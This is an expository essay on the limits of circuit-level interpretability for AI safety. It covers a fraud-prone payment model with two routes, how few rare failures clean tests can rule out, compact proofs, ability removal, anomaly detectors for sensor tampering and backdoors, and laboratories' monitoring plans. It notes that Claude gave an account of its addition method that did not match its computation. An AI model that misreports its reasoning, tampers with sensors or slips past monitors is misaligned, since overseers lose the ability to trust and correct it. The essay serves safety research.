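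Which premise fails can depend on where the researcher draws the circuit's boundary. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2023). An AI constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. During training the answer is always no, but in deployment it finds a situation where the answer is yes. If the circuit includes the check and everything that can follow from it, the same circuit operates in both settings and premise 4 is false. If the circuit includes only the parts that were active in training, premise 4 may be true, but premise 3 is false.

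### A payment model with two routes

Suppose a company uses a model to approve or hold payments. The model should approve a payment only if the account number in the request matches the one on file. Researchers find a circuit, C, that compares the two numbers and adds 2 to the margin of "approve" over "hold" when they match. The model also has a second route, D, which adds 2 whenever the company has paid that supplier before. The rest of the model subtracts 1.

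| Supplier | Account number | Full model | Without D | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Matches | 1 (approve) | 1 (approve) | Approve |
| New | Differs | −1 (hold) | −1 (hold) | Hold |
| Known | Matches | 3 (approve) | 1 (approve) | Approve |
| Known | Differs | 1 (approve) | −1 (hold) | Hold |

If the tests include only the first three kinds of request, the model gets everything right, and C gives the same answers without D. C is also a safe procedure, since comparing account numbers is what the company wants. But the model approves the fourth kind of request, a familiar fraud in which a criminal poses as a regular supplier and asks for payment to a new account.

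The researchers could have discovered D without testing the fourth kind. On the third kind, removing C lowers the margin only from 3 to 1, so the model still approves the payment. They would not have seen this if they had only checked whether C reproduces the model's answers.

The other patterns would need different tests. Under selection, D might handle known suppliers and C new ones, so tests on new suppliers would show no trace of D, even in the margins. Under competition, C might subtract 3 for a mismatch. That outweighs D when D adds 2, but not when D adds 5 for a supplier known for twenty years. Under backup, D contributes nothing while C works, so the model handles all four kinds correctly until an edit or further training damages C.

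### What 1,000 clean tests can rule out

Now suppose the researchers have a test that would detect D on any prompt where it acts. They run it on 1,000 prompts and never find D. If D acts on a share p of inputs, and the prompts are independent random samples of what the model will see in use, the chance of missing it every time is

(1 − p)^1000

If the true rate is 0.3%, the chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 independent trials is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. Researchers who see none can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 30,000 cases in ten million uses.

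After n clean tests, the limit is roughly 3/n. To lower it to one expected case in ten million uses, the researchers would need 30 million clean tests, three times the number of uses.

The 0.3% limit is too low if the prompts resemble each other. Wang and colleagues generated their indirect object sentences from 15 templates. If the template determines whether a second route acts, 1,000 such sentences amount to only 15 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 18%.

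The calculation also fails if the tests don't resemble actual use. Testing a thousand requests from honest suppliers provides very little evidence about fraud, because criminals choose the requests that work.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* discusses the same difficulty for catastrophic outputs, whose frequency is extremely slow to estimate by random sampling. ARC would like to estimate such quantities from a model's weights instead. It has an algorithm that estimates an MLP's average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. However, the algorithm's error guarantee is an average over many possible settings of the weights, so the estimate for one trained network could be much worse.

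### Proofs that don't need a unique explanation

One reply to the four-premise argument is that we can drop premise 2 if we can bound how much everything outside the circuit affects the output. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

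The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Attending fully to a number raises its logit about 22 above the others, on average.

A simplified calculation with these averages shows how a proof can use this. When the model reads 40, 38, 38, 38, about 80% of its attention goes to 40 and 20% to the three 38s, so 40 leads 38 by about 13 logits. Suppose we don't understand the rest of the model but can show that it never changes a lead by more than 5 logits. The answer must then be 40, even if the rest of the model contains one or more other routes to an answer.

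For the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, attention splits 53% to 47% and the lead is only about 1.5. The unexplained part could reverse that lead, so the proof has to count the sequence as an error, even though the model may well get it right. An incomplete explanation therefore weakens the guarantee without making it false.

Gross and colleagues call this a *pessimal ablation*, because the proof replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values would do the most damage.

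The 102 proof strategies rely on the explanation to different degrees. The simplest runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. A "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To check 7, 40, 30, 12, for example, it's enough to check the sequences that keep 40 as the largest number and 12 as the last, and contain at most one of 7 and 30. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The "sub-cubic" proofs use more of the explanation, including the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size.

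| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any method. Wu and colleagues used them this way for networks that multiply permutations. If two explanations of one network both give valid limits, we can rely on the tighter limit without deciding which explanation is right.

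But a guarantee of average accuracy is weaker than a guarantee of safety. The cubic proof still allows about 787,000 wrong sequences, and someone could use the model mostly on those. A proof also needs a formal definition of the behaviour, which is harder to write for "don't help with anything harmful" than for "output the largest number".

Compact proofs are also hard to scale. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice. Compact proofs avoid premise 2 for their models, which have one layer and no MLP, but can't yet do so for a model like Claude or GPT-6.

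### Explaining a decision to an auditor

An auditor who asks why the model approved one payment is asking about a single past output, so premise 3 doesn't matter. Selection is also harmless as long as researchers trace that particular request, and so is an inactive backup.

Problems can arise even when the routes' contributions simply add. Suppose the payment went to a known supplier whose account number matched. The company could accurately report that the model approved it because the numbers matched, since C compares the numbers and contributed 2 to the margin. But it could report just as accurately that the model approved the payment because the supplier was known, and either route would have been enough on its own.

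This gives a company some freedom to choose the more respectable explanation. If D used the supplier's nationality instead of its payment history, the company could still say that the numbers matched and support the claim with a faithful circuit. An auditor should therefore ask for every route's contribution to the margin, and for the model's answer after researchers remove C alone, D alone, and both. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, since Claude has described a method of addition that didn't match its computation.

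An explanation that depends on the analyst's settings would fail Mahale's filing criterion, but one that leaves out D could still pass if most analysts use methods that stop after finding a sufficient circuit.

An auditor may also ask a more general question, such as whether the model *always* checks the account number. Answering yes makes a claim about future inputs, so it requires all four premises, and even very good evidence about one decision is not enough.

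### Removing a harmful ability

Editing a circuit to remove a harmful ability depends heavily on premise 2, because the ability survives if any other route through the model can produce it. For example, when researchers removed GPT-2 small's name mover heads, self-repair kept the model's answers almost unchanged.

An edit can also appear to remove an ability when it has only weakened it. Suppose A adds 2 to the margin, B adds 0.5 and everything else contributes −1. Removing A lowers the margin from 1.5 to −0.5, so the model fails every test. But if a user adds a hint that raises the margin by 0.8, it reaches 0.3 and the ability returns. With B removed as well, the same hint would leave the margin at −0.2. Accuracy without the hint is zero after either edit, so the editor has to measure margins to see that B remains.

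A reasonable procedure is to remove one circuit, search the damaged model for another, and repeat until the searches find nothing and the margins stop falling. Searching the damaged model matters because a perfect backup can't be detected in the intact one. The result still depends on the prompts. If they are all in English, the searches will miss a circuit that acts only on requests in Welsh.

Components can also compete, so one that seems to contribute to a harmful ability may actually suppress it. In that case, removing the component makes the model better at the harmful task. Strengthening it may stop the harmful outputs, but the procedure that produces them remains in the model.

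Removing a harmful ability also involves a trade-off between eliminating it fully and preserving the model's other abilities. Li and Subramani's results suggest that circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs are too coarse for this, while circuits of single neurons vary too much between examples. Removing the neurons found on some harmful prompts could easily leave the ability intact on others.

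Researchers can use a circuit to decide which parts of a model to edit, but the claim that an ability has been removed is about the whole model. The best evidence for that claim is therefore a serious but failed attempt to recover the ability, using new wording, hints and perhaps a little further training.

### Can a monitor tell two mechanisms apart?

A monitor can check each output as it occurs and flag those that the model produced in an unusual way. This doesn't require showing in advance that the usual mechanism will always operate. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed this approach in 2022 under the name *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

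In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether such a check is always possible. His motivating case is an AI that predicts what sensors will show and picks actions that lead to good readings. In training, the AI predicts pictures of happy people because it predicts that people will be happy. But it could also predict those pictures because an action would tamper with the cameras. If tampering is easier than making people happy, the AI may choose to tamper.

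You can't tell the two cases apart by looking at the predicted pictures. Christiano hopes that the model's internal activity differs enough for a monitor to distinguish them, even if nobody has ever seen an example of tampering.

His best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and seeing whether a^n divided by n leaves remainder a. With a = 2, 13 passes because 2^13 = 8,192 leaves remainder 2, and 15 fails because 2^15 = 32,768 leaves remainder 8.

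The Fermat primality test checks whether n divides aⁿ − a. All primes pass for every choice of a, and so do some rare composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because it has no repeated prime factor and because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor minus one) all divide 560. A prime passes more simply, because its only prime factor is itself. The test therefore gives the same output through two different mechanisms, and its result doesn't show which one was responsible.

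A better test, Rabin–Miller, can separate them by looking at smaller powers on the way to a^(n−1). For 561, 2^140 leaves remainder 67, and 67² leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have a square with remainder 1, so 561 isn't prime.

The two mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently, but mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before they knew how, and there is no obvious way to get automatically from the Fermat test to a test that distinguishes them. Training might likewise produce a model with two mechanisms without producing anything that can tell them apart, so a monitor could exist in principle but be too hard to find.

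Christiano knew of no clear example where two distinct mechanisms lead to the same output and no efficient method can tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He doubted it because the claim was so sweeping, and because failing to find counterexamples was weak evidence when nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

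If the claim is false, more interpretability research won't necessarily help. If no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, understanding the model in some other sense won't provide one. Christiano suggests fallbacks, such as using so many independent sensors that faking all their readings is harder than doing the task properly.

Coexisting routes cause trouble even if the mechanisms can be told apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lays out a three-step plan: define what an explanation is, find explanations for important behaviours, and check whether a particular output happened "because of" a given explanation. When the routes' contributions are added together, the usual route and an unusual one may both contribute to an output, and each may be enough to produce it alone. There is then no simple answer to whether the output happened because of the usual route.

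### How well the detectors work

Most tests use models that researchers have deliberately given two ways of answering. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models that answer correctly if "Alice" appears in the prompt and use a faulty rule if "Bob" does. A detector learns normal activity from easy questions with Alice, then has to pick out the hard questions with Bob.

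The basic method measures how far a new example lies from the normal ones:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a list of measurements from inside the model, μ is its average over the normal examples, and Σ describes how the measurements usually vary together. A deviation counts for more if it's in a direction where normal examples hardly vary.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each detector's score was the chance that it rated a random Bob example as more anomalous than a random Alice example, so guessing would score 50%. The best average was 94% for Mistral but 79% for Llama, and on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks every average was below 80%. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

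These two averages come from detectors that also had access to unlabelled test examples. Detectors trained only on normal data did somewhat worse, and their results matter more if the first failure could be a disaster.

The detectors did about as well when Alice's method and Bob's rule gave the same answer (93% for Mistral, 81% for Llama) as when they differed (96% and 77%). This is encouraging, because checking the answers can't show which procedure the model used when both give the same one. But it's not clear that the detectors were responding to the mechanism. Johnston and colleagues suspected that earlier detectors had partly been responding to the names. When they replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, detection got worse on many tasks and improved only on modular addition. A detector could still be responding to the kind of name in the prompt, which differs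 between the two groups whether or not the model uses a different procedure.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a method that doesn't compare internal activity at all:

1. Collect trusted inputs that the model handles normally.
2. Make many slightly altered versions of the model by sampling weights close to the trained ones.
3. Measure each version's loss on the trusted inputs and on the new input, treating the original model's answer to the new input as correct.
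4. Calculate how strongly the loss on the new input correlates with the losses on the trusted ones.

If a model uses the same weights for two inputs, its losses on them should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the model handles the new input differently.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. On a benchmark with seven kinds of attack and four image datasets, their method averaged 0.93 on a rating of defences, against 0.83 for the next best. In language models, it ranked a triggered input above a normal one at least 98% of the time. It also worked where other detectors had failed, on models designed to disguise their internal activity.

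Backdoors are a favourable case, though. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to depend on weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary tests would expose it. That holds for a rare route that acts only when its trigger appears, but not for route D in the payment model, which contributes to every approved payment to a known supplier. If the trusted inputs include such payments, D counts as normal, and a fraudulent request that relies on D will probably correlate well with the trusted inputs.

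*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that anomaly detection mainly needs better ways to divide a network into mechanisms, and may not need a deep description of each one. Keenan and colleagues do not divide the network at all, because they compare inputs instead of its parts. Their preliminary results suggest that the same correlations can also separate several unusual mechanisms within one model.

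Rare failures also make false alarms a problem. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of unusual cases and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If 30,000 out of ten million uses are unusual, it catches 27,000 but also flags about 498,500 normal uses, so only about one flag in twenty is correct. This may be acceptable if a quick second check follows, but not if a person has to investigate every flag.

### Monitors that only predict

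A monitor may not need to identify mechanisms if it can predict or check the outcome. In the payment example, a few lines of ordinary code could compare the account numbers and block any mismatch. This check would stop the fraud whichever route had approved the payment, even if nobody knew that D existed.

This reply works when the outcome is easy to check. Sensor tampering is hard to detect because the outcome looks fine. A monitor that learns to predict harm from past examples has a related weakness, since harm that arises by a new route may lack the earlier signs. In those cases the monitor's reliability depends on something like premise 3, with the monitor's signals in place of the circuit.

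### The laboratories' statements in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how they interact, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now gives more attention to monitoring models' internal activity and finding out why models misbehaved in particular incidents.

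One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so reading its written reasoning may catch less. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

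These monitors don't rely on the four-premise argument, and they can be useful even if no one has shown that a particular circuit is the only source of a behaviour. Incident investigations are closer to the auditor's question about a single output, so with a task like addition, an investigator could still name one cause where there were two.

Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Two of the leading teams evidently don't expect to have complete explanations soon enough, though neither team's change of direction proves that such explanations are impossible.

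OpenAI has been developing *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

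OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also describes several layers of protection, including alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a restricted environment), safeguards that block harmful use, and monitoring. None of these layers requires a circuit-level explanation. A sandbox limits what a model can do regardless of how many algorithms it contains, as long as the sandbox works.

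Leaving circuits out of a safety case doesn't make it convincing. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects such cases to rest on unprincipled judgements made under pressure to continue. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A case built on sandboxing and monitoring doesn't rely on premise 2, but it still has to show that those safeguards were tested under conditions similar to those in which a much more capable model will encounter them.
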